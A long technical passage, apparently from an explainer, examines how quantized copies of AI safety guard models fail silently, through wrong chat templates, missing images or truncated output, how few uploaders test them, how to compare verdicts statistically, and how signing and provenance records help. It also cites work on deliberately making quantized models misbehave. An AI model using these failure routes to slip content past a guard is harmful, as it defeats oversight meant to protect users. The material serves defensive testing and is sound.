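The survey couldn't compare 71 copies that named no parent, 59 whose parent was no longer on the hub and 23 whose parent was behind a licence gate. Some of these may well be guards. Meta's guards are gated, so checking a copy of Llama Guard 3 would require an account with Meta's approval. The survey also tests only the template inside the file, so it would have missed the fault in the Gemma 4 copy, whose file was correct.

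The tool's default settings are also too lenient for some guards. They treat whitespace differences between a copy and its original as minor, which is reasonable for a chat model. But if a deployer reads the probability of Llama Guard's first token, the guard would never flag anything without the two line breaks at the end of the input.

In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson ran a larger scan for malicious templates, examining template data from about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face, and found no sign of an attack. When the template on a model's page differed from the one in its file, it was usually because the uploader had adapted it to other software. Hodgkinson didn't test whether the adapted templates preserved the model's behaviour.

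### Guards that need an exact format

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models need a written policy and the harmony conversation format from the deployer, and a copy can go wrong with either. Hugging Face's automatic example on the OpenAI page for the 120b model supplies no policy. It sends the prompt "Who are you?" and stops the output after 40 tokens, which is enough to show that the model loads. In real use, that limit would probably cut off the reasoning before the model produced a verdict, and software that treated a missing verdict as approval would pass the content.

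The harmony template exists in several versions. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template* offers a modified version for the general gpt-oss models, combining fixes from Unsloth and ggml. It prevents crashes caused by empty fields and adds protection against prompt injection, which is on by default. This protection could cause problems in a guard model, because if the template blocks or rewrites suspicious text, the guard no longer receives the text it is supposed to classify. The publisher doesn't claim to have tested the template with gpt-oss-safeguard, so an uploader who used it in a copy of that model would have to test it.

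In *Update tokenizer jinja template to support llama.cpp parser and README example*, mrutkows, an IBM employee, proposed rewriting the Jinja template of the guard Granite Guardian 3.2 5B so that llama.cpp, a common conversion tool, could read it. According to the guard's card, reproduced in *Update tokenizer jinja template to support llama.cpp parser*, deployers should use only the specified template, which asks whether a message is harmful and requires "Yes" or "No". Code written for Llama Guard looks for the word "unsafe", so it would miss a "Yes" from this guard.

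In guards that check images, the image input can also go missing. A user in *Cannot produce correct output for images Llama Guard 3 11B vision* found that the guard returned "unsafe" for certain images when run locally with Transformers. On TGI, Hugging Face's program for serving models, it always returned "safe", even with the same prompt.

Someone who replied guessed that TGI was treating the guard as a text-only model or processing the images differently. The prompt the user posted suggests another possibility. It inserts the image's address or data into the text, and it begins and ends with markers from the Llama 2 format instead of Llama 3's. Meta's *Llama Guard 3* guide uses a special marker to show that an image accompanies the text. If the server passed on the address as ordinary text, the guard would have received the address instead of the picture. The user could check this by sending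 several very different images and comparing the probability of "unsafe". If it never changed, the images weren't reaching the model.

### Why a constant "safe" is hard to notice

A guard that calls everything safe still loads, responds at normal speed and returns valid answers, so no one complains. If it instead calls everything unsafe, it blocks every user, and someone reports it within minutes.

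Ordinary accuracy figures can make the broken guard look better than a working one. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies a day and ten are unsafe. Meta reports a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3 8B on English responses. At those rates, a working copy would flag about nine of the ten unsafe replies and 40 of the 990 safe ones, so about 96% of its verdicts would be correct. A guard that always answered "safe" would be correct 99% of the time and raise no false alarms.

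The number of flagged messages is a better signal. Anyone who checks it would notice a drop from about 49 a day to zero, but not every deployer checks. Guards often run as one automatic step in a longer process. Redpanda's *ollama_moderation*, for example, is a data pipeline component that checks chatbot responses with Llama Guard 3 or Google's ShieldGemma through Ollama, and it starts the Ollama server itself by default. A deployer could use it for months without seeing the text that the guard receives.

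A few clearly unsafe prompts will expose the fault in seconds. A working guard that catches 93% of such prompts has about a two-in-a-million chance of missing five in a row, if the misses are independent. Even a guard that catches only 60% would miss all five just 1% of the time. The prompts should come from different hazard categories, because a guard that misses one request for a weapon is more likely to miss the next. The tester also needs a few harmless prompts to detect a guard that labels everything unsafe.

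A copy that labels five different bomb and weapons requests "safe" almost certainly has a fault, but a single unexpected verdict is much weaker evidence of one. In *inconsistent results*, webr3 ran 17 prompts through Meta's original Llama Guard 3 1B 15 times each, and the output varied for five of them. For four of those, the verdict was always "unsafe" and only the hazard category changed. The model labelled the fifth, a news headline about an earthquake in San Francisco, "safe" ten times and "unsafe" five times. A copy whose verdict differs from the original's once on a prompt like that may not have changed at all.

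The same fault can produce opposite symptoms depending on how software reads the output. webr3's script treats anything other than the exact word "safe" on the first line as unsafe, so it would block an empty answer, while any-guardrail would let it pass. Testers should therefore check the raw output as well as the final verdict.

The test prompts also have to pass through the same server, template and code as real messages. A tester who loads the copy in Transformers would have missed the faults that TomTang and the Gemma 4 user found, because both arose when the models were imported into Ollama. If the test fails, the next step is to read the exact text that reaches the model. Ollama can display a model's template, which is how TomTang found that the template was wrong. llama.cpp's server can show the finished prompt without running the model, as *What Is the Right Way to Configure GGUF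 Models?* explains. If the hazard categories are missing from that text, the template is at fault. If the text is correct, the tester can compare the token numbers with those from the original model and then check the output layer.

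## What uploaders test and what an adequate test would measure

Uploaders could catch many of these faults by testing their files before publishing them. To see how often they test, this section uses fifteen Hugging Face cards for converted copies of Llama Guard 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. The cards come from twelve uploaders, none of whom developed the guards. The sample isn't random, so its proportions are only a rough guide to guard copies in general.

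### Fifteen model cards

| What the card reports about the uploader's own files | Cards | Downloads in the last month |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classification, compared with the original | 2 | 44 |
| Perplexity, KL divergence and general benchmarks | 1 | 1,243 |
| The answer to one harmless prompt | 1 | 20 |
| No test results | 11 | 7,064 |

The two copies counted as having safety results, both from Red Hat, account for about 0.5% of the downloads. This share is approximate because the download figures come from different dates and one of the eleven untested copies has no figure. Red Hat's FP8 copy and İSKİ's copy of Qwen3Guard also have safety results, and counting them would bring the total to four cards out of 17.

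Low rates of testing are normal on the hub. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, found evaluation results for 15.9% of 456,545 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face and risk documentation for 2.2%.

Three of the fifteen cards repeat the developer's claims about the original model. On Hugging Face, Mungert reprints Meta's scores for Llama Guard 3 without saying that they are for other files, so a reader could mistake Meta's 8-bit results for a test of Mungert's own 8-bit file. Mungert's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B GGUF Models* repeats Alibaba's claim of "state-of-the-art performance", also without saying that it refers to the original. QuantFactory's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B-GGUF* repeats the same claim under the heading "Original Model Card", so readers can at least tell where it came from.

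Several uploaders seem to have treated the guard as an ordinary chat model. The example in ShahzebKhoso's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* card sends the guard "Hello, Qwen!" and an instruction to be a helpful assistant. In *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B GGUF*, the uploader geoffmunn says that the model is not a classifier, recommends particular versions for coding and logic, and shows it writing the replies to users. TensorBlock gives each file a short quality label, and marks Q8_0 "not recommended" although its quality loss is "extremely low". This advice may suit someone short of memory, but it steers deployers away from the file most likely to preserve the guard's verdicts.

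AMAImedia tested *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B NOESIS AWQ INT4*, its 4-bit copy of a guard model, with a single prompt asking whether the text "Hello, world" was safe. The copy output "Yes" and then repeated the question and answer until it reached its limit of 20 tokens. AMAImedia marked this as a pass and called it "coherent safety classification". The guard should output one line giving the safety level and another giving the category, so the copy was probably continuing the text. The example code leaves out the guard's chat template, which would explain this. A copy that had lost all ability to recognise danger could have passed the same test.

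geoffmunn opens the *Qwen3Guard Stream 8B* card with the warning "These don't work!" and explains that llama.cpp can't run this kind of guard correctly. That warning makes the card more useful than most, even though it includes no test of the converted files. Its table of answers to 17 questions only compares the guard's three sizes. The converted files are still on the page, and people downloaded them 105 times in a month.

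### What the eaddario card measures

The most detailed GGUF card in the sample is eaddario's *Experimental layer-wise quantization of meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B*. It reports perplexity, KL divergence and five general benchmarks for twelve compressed versions of the guard, but no test of whether any of them can distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones.

For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

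where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The 16-bit guard has a perplexity of 6.55 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On average, it is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 6.55 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity ignores how a model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. localbench, in *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, points out that two models can therefore have similar perplexity but very different predictions. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the predictions directly:

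D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) ln(P(*x*) / Q(*x*)).

The sum runs over every token *x* in the vocabulary. P(*x*) is the probability the original gives that token, and Q(*x*) is the probability the copy gives it. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and grows as they differ more. According to llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation, the program saves the 16-bit model's scores in a file and compares each compressed version's scores with them. The card reports the average over the whole text.

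| Version | File size | Perplexity | KL divergence | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.10 GB | 6.555 | – | 57.65 |
| Q8_0 | 7.73 GB | 6.569 | 0.0048 | 57.79 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.41 GB | 6.908 | 0.0558 | 57.33 |
| Q4_K_M, plain conversion | 4.92 GB | 6.732 | 0.0308 | 58.35 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.31 GB | 8.269 | 0.2400 | 55.81 |

The first two measures rank the files in a plausible order. Q3_K_S is about fifty times as far from the 16-bit guard as Q8_0 is, and its perplexity is 26% higher than the 16-bit guard's.

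The benchmarks are much less informative. The plain Q4_K_M file scores higher than the 16-bit guard it came from, and one 3-bit version ties with that guard. With only 750 questions per benchmark, differences of a point or so are mostly noise. The questions cover science, common sense and general knowledge, which a guard hardly needs. Even the 16-bit guard answers only 38% of the general knowledge questions correctly.

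These scores also influence which files eaddario publishes. The uploader makes versions with different calibration texts, which determine the weights to round most carefully, and keeps the versions with the best scores. This favours versions that are better at predicting Wikipedia text and answering general questions, so the uploader could discard one that better preserves the guard's verdicts.

An earlier version of the card, *GGUF and "i-matrix" quantized versions of meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B*, reports different results for files with the same names. Its Q8_0 file had a KL divergence of 0.0016 and its Q4_K_M file 0.0279. The later files diverge two to three times as much from the original model, because eaddario had started storing less important layers at lower precision to save space. A deployer who downloaded Q8_0 again would have received a smaller, less faithful file. The earlier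 card also gives Q5_K_S and Q3_K_S the same perplexity to six decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error, since their KL divergences differ by a factor of 17.

### Why closeness on Wikipedia is not agreement on harmful prompts

A small KL divergence can flip a verdict, and a slightly larger one can leave it unchanged. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.52 and "safe" 0.48, and the copy gives them 0.495 and 0.505. The divergence is

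0.52 ln(0.52/0.495) + 0.48 ln(0.48/0.505) ≈ 0.00125.

That is about a quarter of the average for eaddario's Q8_0 file, but the verdict changes from unsafe to safe at a threshold of 0.5. If the probability of "unsafe" instead falls from 0.995 to 0.990, the divergence is about 0.0015 and the verdict stays the same. Whether the verdict changes depends on how close the original probability was to the threshold, which KL divergence doesn't measure.

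The average on the card also comes from Wikipedia articles, which are the wrong kind of text for testing a guard. They contain no list of hazard categories and no instruction to give a verdict, so the test never measures the guard's choice between "safe" and "unsafe". They also contain few jailbreaks, and eaddario's test covers only English. A copy could predict Wikipedia articles almost perfectly and still handle a threat in German slang differently from the original.

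A divergence score can also overstate how much a file has worsened as a guard. Much of Q3_K_S's divergence, for example, may come from tokens that the guard never uses in a verdict. A high divergence is a good reason to be suspicious of a file, but divergence doesn't measure how many verdicts changed.

Some uploaders report a measure that is closer to a count of changed verdicts. Unsloth's *dynamic 3.0 ggufs* reports "top-1 accuracy", the share of positions at which the copy and the original have the same most likely next token. One of Unsloth's 1-bit versions of a Qwen model scores about 72%. If an uploader measured this only at the token where a guard gives its verdict, it would equal the share of unchanged verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. However, Unsloth's figure is for a general model and covers every kind of token.

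### Running the original and the copy on the same prompts

An adequate test runs the original and the copy on the same labelled prompts, both harmless and unsafe, and compares their verdicts one by one. Testers should record which revision of the original and which file of the copy they tested, and keep the scores as well as the verdicts.

The copy should run in the deployer's own software, with the same template and threshold. Some tools make this easy. Mozilla.ai's *llamafile granite guardian* guide shows how to run IBM's Granite Guardian from either the original weights, at about 16 GB, or a 6.92 GB compressed copy. Switching between them changes only one setting, and both return verdicts in the same form.

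The software used to run the models can also distort the comparison. In *antares 1b GGUF*, mattjoyce warns that llama.cpp's server uses its own sampling settings for any that the user's program omits, and that one of Ollama's interfaces adds a chat template to prompts that already have one. To catch the second fault, mattjoyce compares the number of tokens in a finished prompt with the number the server reports receiving. A guard test should also turn off random sampling, or some verdicts will differ for reasons unrelated to the conversion. Running the original model twice shows how much random variation remains.

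Suppose a tester runs 1,000 unsafe prompts through both versions. The original catches 900 and the copy catches 895.

| | Copy flags it | Copy misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flags it | 878 | 22 | 900 |
| Original misses it | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The copy lost 22 catches and gained 17. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether a difference this lopsided could easily be chance. It uses only the prompts on which the two versions disagree:

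(22 − 17)² / (22 + 17) = 25/39 ≈ 0.64.

The test result is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so there is no good evidence that the copy's recall is lower. The 39 disagreements would have to split about 26 to 13 to reach significance. But these disagreements are 3.9% of all verdicts, and reporting only the recall figures of 90.0% and 89.5% would hide nearly all of them.

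A non-significant result also doesn't prove that recall is unchanged. These figures are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.7 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. Pairing narrows this range, which would have been more than twice as wide if the tester had given each version a different set of 1,000 prompts.

The tester should make the same table for harmless prompts, where a flip adds or removes a false alarm, because results from only one kind of test can mislead. mattjoyce tested nine versions of Antares, a Cisco model that searches code for security weaknesses. The 2-bit version scored zero on the main test but had a perfect score on code without the weakness, because it never managed to report anything.

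Red Hat's tests come close to this design, but its cards give only F1 and recall, not flips. The scores still show that some verdicts flipped. On JBB Behaviors, a set of harmful and harmless requests, the 8-bit integer copy that Red Hat tested had the same recall as the original (0.860), but its F1 rose from 0.860 to 0.864. The copy must therefore have passed at least one harmless request that the original had flagged. If Red Hat kept the individual verdicts, it could publish the flips without running another test.

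### Categories, languages and the number of prompts

Flips can concentrate in one kind of message. Suppose 70 of the 1,000 unsafe prompts concern self-harm, and 15 of the 22 lost catches are among them. The copy then misses 15 self-harm prompts that the original caught, about a fifth of the category, although its overall recall has barely changed. Languages need separate counts for the same reason. A test in English alone would have missed the jump in German false positives reported on the *Llama Guard 3 1B INT4* card.

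Results for one copy also don't predict where another will fail. Red Hat's 4-bit copy of Llama Guard 4 lost the most recall on the stereotypes set, where the 8-bit integer copy did slightly better than the original.

Separate counts need many prompts, because finding no flips in a small group is weak evidence of a low flip rate. If a copy has a true flip rate of *r*, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *r* of about 3/*n*. With no flips in 300 prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A product that checks 100,000 similar messages a day could still have up to about 1,000 changed verdicts daily.

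DanKau converted a guard model from Fastino to ONNX, a format that many programs can run, and reports in *G2-Guard (ONNX)* that the copy gave the same label as the original on all 94 test inputs. That result alone is consistent with a flip rate of up to 3.1%. But DanKau also found that the numerical outputs of the two versions differed by at most about four millionths. Very few messages can score that close to the threshold, so the true flip rate is probably far below 3.1%. This argument doesn't work for a quantized copy, which has much larger errors.

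Llama Guard 3 8B has 14 hazard categories and supports eight languages. Testing 300 unsafe prompts for every combination would take 33,600 prompts. A more practical design uses 300 per category, or 4,200 in total, spread evenly over the languages. That gives 525 prompts per language but only 37 or 38 per combination, so a fault limited to, for example, privacy violations in Thai could still go undetected. If the 14 categories and eight languages are tested as 22 separate groups, about one will look significant by chance at the 5% level. An unexpected result in one group is therefore a reason to test more prompts of that kind before rejecting the file.

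### Cost and who could run the tests

The test would take little computing time. Suppose the tester adds 4,200 harmless prompts, for 8,400 in total, and each takes 400 tokens of input and five of output. On eaddario's Apple computer, the Q4_K_M guard processes 312 input tokens a second and generates 28 output tokens a second, so the whole test would take about three and a half hours. Testing all twelve of eaddario's versions would take around 41 hours at that speed, so anyone with a suitable computer could do it over a weekend.

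Renting a guard would cost even less, about 60 cents for the same test, based on the $0.18 per million tokens that the hosting company DeepInfra charges for *Llama Guard 4 12B*. However, a hosted guard may be a compressed copy, so a tester shouldn't treat it as the original without knowing which version the host runs.

Preparing the test takes more work than running it, because someone has to find or write thousands of suitable prompts, label them under the guard's own policy and check translations. Chakraborti and colleagues note that thorough evaluation may be too much for small teams of volunteers. Many uploaders also work too fast to spend much time on each model. In a request thread on Hugging Face, a user asked for a GGUF version of Llama Guard 4. The request was number 2,524, and the reply was "It's queued, but might fail".

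mattjoyce shows that one uploader can still do a lot. The Antares tests used 499 tasks on a single consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. When a first run put the 8-bit version ahead of the 16-bit one, mattjoyce repeated both three times and the difference disappeared. Of more than a dozen other GGUF repositories for the same model that mattjoyce checked, none published any measurements. Antares isn't a guard, but its tests are more laborious than a guard's, since the model has to explore a whole code repository in each task.

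Developers, uploaders and deployers could also share the work. If a developer published the original model's verdict and score for every prompt in a public set, uploaders would not have to run the original, which needs the most memory. They could then test each file once and publish which verdicts changed, and a hub could automate that step. Deployers would still need a shorter test of their own, because only they know which template, threshold and software they will use and what their users write.

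Deployers can avoid most of the labelling by running both versions on their own messages. They can count differing verdicts without any labels, and if 39 out of 1,000 differ, someone has to read only those 39 to decide which version was right. Ordinary traffic contains few unsafe messages, though, so a deployer would still need a separate set of unsafe prompts.

### Prompts that the guard may have seen before

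Critics of public benchmarks object that the model may have been trained on the test prompts. Guards are vulnerable to this because public safety datasets are limited in number, and developers and uploaders use the same ones.

Calibration can also expose a copy to test prompts. GaleneAI's *Llama-3.1-NemoGuard-8B Content Safety* was the most downloaded copy in the sample, with 4,012 downloads in a month. GaleneAI set the scales for its 4-bit conversion using about 4,000 examples from NVIDIA's public Aegis 2.0 dataset, on which NVIDIA had trained the guard. tengsnake's *Llama Guard 4 12B NVFP4* links to ToxicChat, presumably as calibration text, and ToxicChat is also one of the 39 sets in Red Hat's tests.

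Training on the test prompts matters less for a comparison than for an absolute score. If the original was trained on them, its recall is too high, but the copy's recall is probably too high by a similar amount. The number of flips is more likely to be too low, because a guard tends to be more confident about messages it was trained on with their labels, so their scores are further from the threshold. Calibrating a copy on the test prompts can hide further errors, because the conversion then fits those prompts better than new ones.

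Both effects make a copy look more faithful than it is, so many flips on a public set are still good evidence of a problem, but few flips are weaker evidence that the copy is sound. A tester can check for these effects by writing a few hundred new prompts in the same categories and comparing the flip rates. Keeping those prompts private keeps them out of later training data but prevents outsiders from repeating the test, which is already a weakness of Meta's internal results. A reasonable compromise is to publish results on a public set and keep a smaller private set as a check.

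## The case for recording and signing a model's origin

A test result only helps a deployer who has the same file as the tester and knows which original it came from. Specialists in software supply-chain security, the study of how programs get from their authors to their users, think publishers should provide this information in a form outsiders can check. Software has long had a similar problem, because most people download finished programs and never see the source code. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) gives the example of the Debian operating system. In Debian's tests, over 96% of packages are identical byte for byte when rebuilt from source, so anyone can check the published file.

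### Tags, hashes and pinned revisions

The base-model tag, where an uploader enters the parent model's name, is the weakest kind of record. Uploaders who fill it in are usually right, but Hugging Face doesn't check the name against the weights.

A file hash is more exact. It is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file, usually with the SHA-256 algorithm. Changing one byte gives a completely different code, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same code. Hugging Face shows the hash of each large file, so this record exists for nearly every copy. If testers published the hash with their results, deployers could confirm within minutes that they had the same file.

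Deployers can also pin a revision, so that their software always downloads the repository as it stood after a particular change. When eaddario replaced a Q8_0 copy of Llama Guard 3 with a smaller, less faithful file of the same name, deployers who had pinned the earlier revision would have kept getting the old file. They would also have missed any later fix to the template, so someone has to decide when to update the pin.

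In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) tested how six small chat models react to company earnings, using Q8_0 files from Qwen, bartowski and TheBloke. Khaybullina took more care than most users of converted models, pinning the revision of every conversion and tokenizer and publishing the files' SHA-256 hashes, so anyone can obtain the same six files. But Khaybullina points out that the pinned tokenizers don't show which revision of the source weights a converter used, or at what precision. This applies even to the files that Qwen converted itself.

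Two of the six files also split text differently from the developers' own tokenizers. Khaybullina avoided the problem by giving every model the official token IDs directly. Checking only the hashes would not have revealed it, because a hash matches whether or not the file has a fault.

### What a signature adds

A hash on a web page is only as trustworthy as the page, since someone who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. Cryptographic signatures solve this with a pair of keys. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature but not to create a new signature.

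In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file. To verify a download, the user's program hashes the files again, compares the hashes with those in the manifest and checks the signature. For a guard model, the signature covers the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights, provided they are in the folder.

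Keeping a private key secret for years is difficult, so many publishers use Sigstore, a free signing service. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email account, and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the verifier to enter the identity they expect, because a valid signature from a stranger would otherwise pass.

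Some large developers now sign their releases. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models with the OpenSSF project's tools, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to bring the standard to Kaggle, Google's model hub. These announcements concern developers' own releases, and a signature on NVIDIA's guard wouldn't cover GaleneAI's 4-bit copy of it.

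Signatures also don't protect users who don't check them. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that hard-to-use tools can lead people to configure signing wrongly or skip verification. IBM tells users to download the full weight files, make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any file, install a separate program and run it with IBM's signing address. A deployer who fetches a single GGUF file through Ollama is unlikely to do anything similar.

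A model hub could make a file's origin easier to check by following the example of PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. PyPI's page for *gguf-clone*, a tool for making quantized files, displays a signed statement with the package file's hash and the automated workflow that published it, so readers can see where the file came from without installing anything.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. The two main formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models. An uploader could use either format to list a guard's parent model, tokenizer, licence and conversion tool, with a hash for each file. A base-model tag can't record most of this information.

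Signing a record of a model's origin shows who wrote it and reveals later edits, but it doesn't make the record accurate, because an uploader can sign a record that contains mistakes. ralphbean notes in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that model signatures, bills of materials and records of how someone built a model can all use the same signed format. One tool could then check all of them.

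Good counts of models with a bill of materials are hard to find. Many uploaders leave out much simpler information, such as the licence or the parent model's name, so probably few hobbyists' copies include a bill of materials.

### Why the signature stops at the conversion

If a developer signs the folder that contains a 16-bit guard model, none of the hashes in the signed manifest will match a quantized GGUF copy, because the copy is a different file. The signature is still valid for the original folder, but a deployer who downloaded only the copy can't use it to verify that file.

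An uploader can include the developer's signature with an unchanged copy of a model, because the signature is a separate file. But if the uploader rewrites the model card, the signature check will fail unless the verifier excludes the card.

Uploaders can sign their own conversions, but Liu and Tsai explain that such a signature proves only that the uploader published the file. An uploader who had altered the developer's weights could sign the result just as easily, so the signature doesn't prove that the file came from those weights.

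To restore the link, an uploader can sign a statement of exactly how they made the file. Someone else can then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai looked for the information this requires in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. In the table, a tensor is one of a model's several hundred arrays of weights, and the importance matrix is an optional file that guides the rounding.

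| What the statement should contain | What uploaders usually provide |
|---|---|
| Hash of the source weights | The parent's name, often without a revision |
| Hash of the importance matrix, if used | Sometimes the matrix itself |
| Precision of every tensor | A short label; the details are in the file's header |
| llama.cpp release | Stated on 19 of the 198 cards |
| Compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings | No complete record in any of the 198 |
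| Hashes of the template and tokenizer | The template and tokenizer, usually inside the file |
| Hash of the finished file | Shown by the hub |

The source weights and any importance matrix were available for up to 148 of the 198 repositories. Build information was missing from all of them, partly because GGUF has no standard field for it. Two publishers with standard card templates produced 18 of the 19 cards that listed the llama.cpp release, so a few large uploaders could improve the record considerably with a small change.

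IBM comes closer than most publishers to fully recording the origin of its own converted guards. Its *gguf* repository contains the automated process that converts Granite Guardian and lists llama.cpp releases that worked for recent versions. It lists release b8742 for Granite Guardian 4.1 8B but two releases for the 3.3 8B guard, so a reader can't tell which of the two produced a particular 3.3 file. The basic test in this process checks that a model downloads, starts and responds, so a guard that labels everything safe would pass.

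An individual's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, describes a signed record with hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the conversion tool. It has not been adopted as a standard. Liu and Tsai object that a hash identifies the tool but doesn't describe how to rebuild it on another kind of computer. The draft also doesn't require the record to include the importance matrix.

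### The file labelled Q4_K_M

A quantization label can be a poor guide to a file's actual precision. In 2026, a Reddit user complained about a copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general model with 177 billion weights, according to a summary in Daily News, *Reddit User Exposes Potentially Mislabeled GGUF Model Quantizations by AtomicChat*. AtomicChat had labelled the file Q4_K_M, but the user reportedly found that most of its tensors were in IQ2_S, a format of about 2.5 bits per weight. According to the summary, the label made a lower-precision file look unusually fast and small for its quality.

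The publisher's card, AtomicChat's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, confirms that the file contains IQ2_S tensors. It also gives a breakdown of the 92.9 GB version, including the "expert" weights. The model uses only a small part of these weights for each token.

| Part of the model | Format | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for short sequences of tokens | Q5_1 | 41% |
| Expert weights, gate and up layers | IQ2_S, with some IQ3_S | 29% |
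| Expert weights, down layers | IQ4_NL | 24% |
| Everything else | Q8_0 | 5% |

None of these groups uses the Q4_K format. AtomicChat says the file averages 4.27 bits per weight and that it chooses the closest standard label so that other software can recognise the file. Even by that rule, the label looks wrong, because IQ4_XS uses about 4.25 bits, while TensorBlock's Q4_K_M copy of Llama Guard 3 averages 4.9. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* guide lists a 93.7 GB version of the same model as IQ4_XS, and Unsloth's version with a Q4_K label is 111.3 GB.

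The suggestion of deceit has less support. The file's name includes "4.27bpw", and AtomicChat publishes the full quantization command. However, the card's explanation is undated, so AtomicChat may have added it after the complaint. Elsewhere, the card recommends Q4_K_M as the default without warning that this version departs from the usual mix.

A statement listing the precision of every tensor would have prevented this dispute, but signing the file wouldn't have, because AtomicChat could have signed it under the same name. The file's header already lists each tensor's precision, so a deployer who wants to know what a "4-bit" guard contains should read it.

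### When someone can repeat a conversion exactly

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 files that bartowski had uploaded for four Qwen models with 0.8 to 7 billion weights. This uploader publishes more information than most, including the 16-bit source file, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release. Using only what the model cards disclosed, Liu and Tsai matched one of the eight files, the 7B model's Q8_0 file.

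Much of the missing information was the precision of each tensor. The usual Q4_K_M settings didn't produce the mix of precisions that bartowski had used for the three smaller models. When Liu and Tsai copied the mix from the published files' headers, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. They also tried all 23 published formats of the smallest model. None matched when they relied on the format's label alone, but all 23 matched once they had the right mix.

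On an Apple processor, they also had to change how the program calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. A processor can round after both the multiplication and the addition, or only once at the end. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, so rounding twice gives 0.01. Rounding once gives 0.0088. Real errors are far smaller, but the quantizer compares many possible scales for each block of weights, and a tiny difference can change which one it chooses.

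A compiler setting turns off the combined calculation. In Liu and Tsai's test, using this setting made the files from the two kinds of processor identical and raised perplexity by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error. A proposal to make the setting the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

A verifier can realistically reproduce the uploaded file exactly if the uploader used a recent llama.cpp release, published the source file and any importance matrix, and recorded the precision of each tensor and the build settings. The verifier needs the original matrix because recalculating it gives slightly different values. When Liu and Tsai recalculated a matrix using the same text and llama.cpp release, the values typically differed by about 0.006%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the finished file.

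Q8_0 files are the easiest to reproduce because this format doesn't involve the same search for scales. In two Q8_0 files, one tensor still came out differently on the Apple processor. The affected blocks contained only zeros, and the stored codes represented the same numbers, so the difference would have changed the hash but couldn't have changed the model's output.

Older files can be harder to match. Liu and Tsai failed to match only one file, even after trying six builds. It was a Q4_K_M conversion made with a 2024 release of llama.cpp, and that release's output depended on the processor used to compile it. Copies of Llama Guard 3 from the same period may have the same problem. If so, outsiders would have to infer the copies' source from the weights.

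A matching hash is very strong evidence that the file came from the stated source. A mismatch is much harder to interpret, since an honest uploader with a different compiler could have produced it. Rebuilding only part of the file is a poor shortcut. If someone has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks and the verifier rebuilds *k* of them at random, the chance of finding an altered block is roughly

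1 − e^(−*km*/*N*).

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered blocks, a verifier would have to rebuild about 810,000 blocks, and would still need the source weights.

Most deployers won't repeat conversions themselves. Liu and Tsai suggest that independent groups do it and publish signed results in a public log, so that others can rely on their work. This would be useful for popular guard copies, which many companies may run but none may have a strong reason to check.

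### Signing a test result instead of only a file

These records identify a file, its source and its signer, but their main limit is that they contain no information about the guard's verdicts. If a faulty conversion makes the copy call every message safe, the uploader can still sign it, and repeating the conversion would reproduce the fault. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) also showed that someone can deliberately make a quantized model behave differently from the full-precision version.

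Attested evaluation addresses this limit by tying a test score to a particular file. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps even the machine's owner from interfering. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's cloud service.

The model's provider and the auditor each encrypt their files and send them to the protected environment. The environment hashes the model, the test code and the test prompts, then runs the test. The hardware then signs a statement that links those hashes to the score, and the environment publishes the statement in a public log. Anyone with a copy of the model can hash it and check whether the score belongs to that file.

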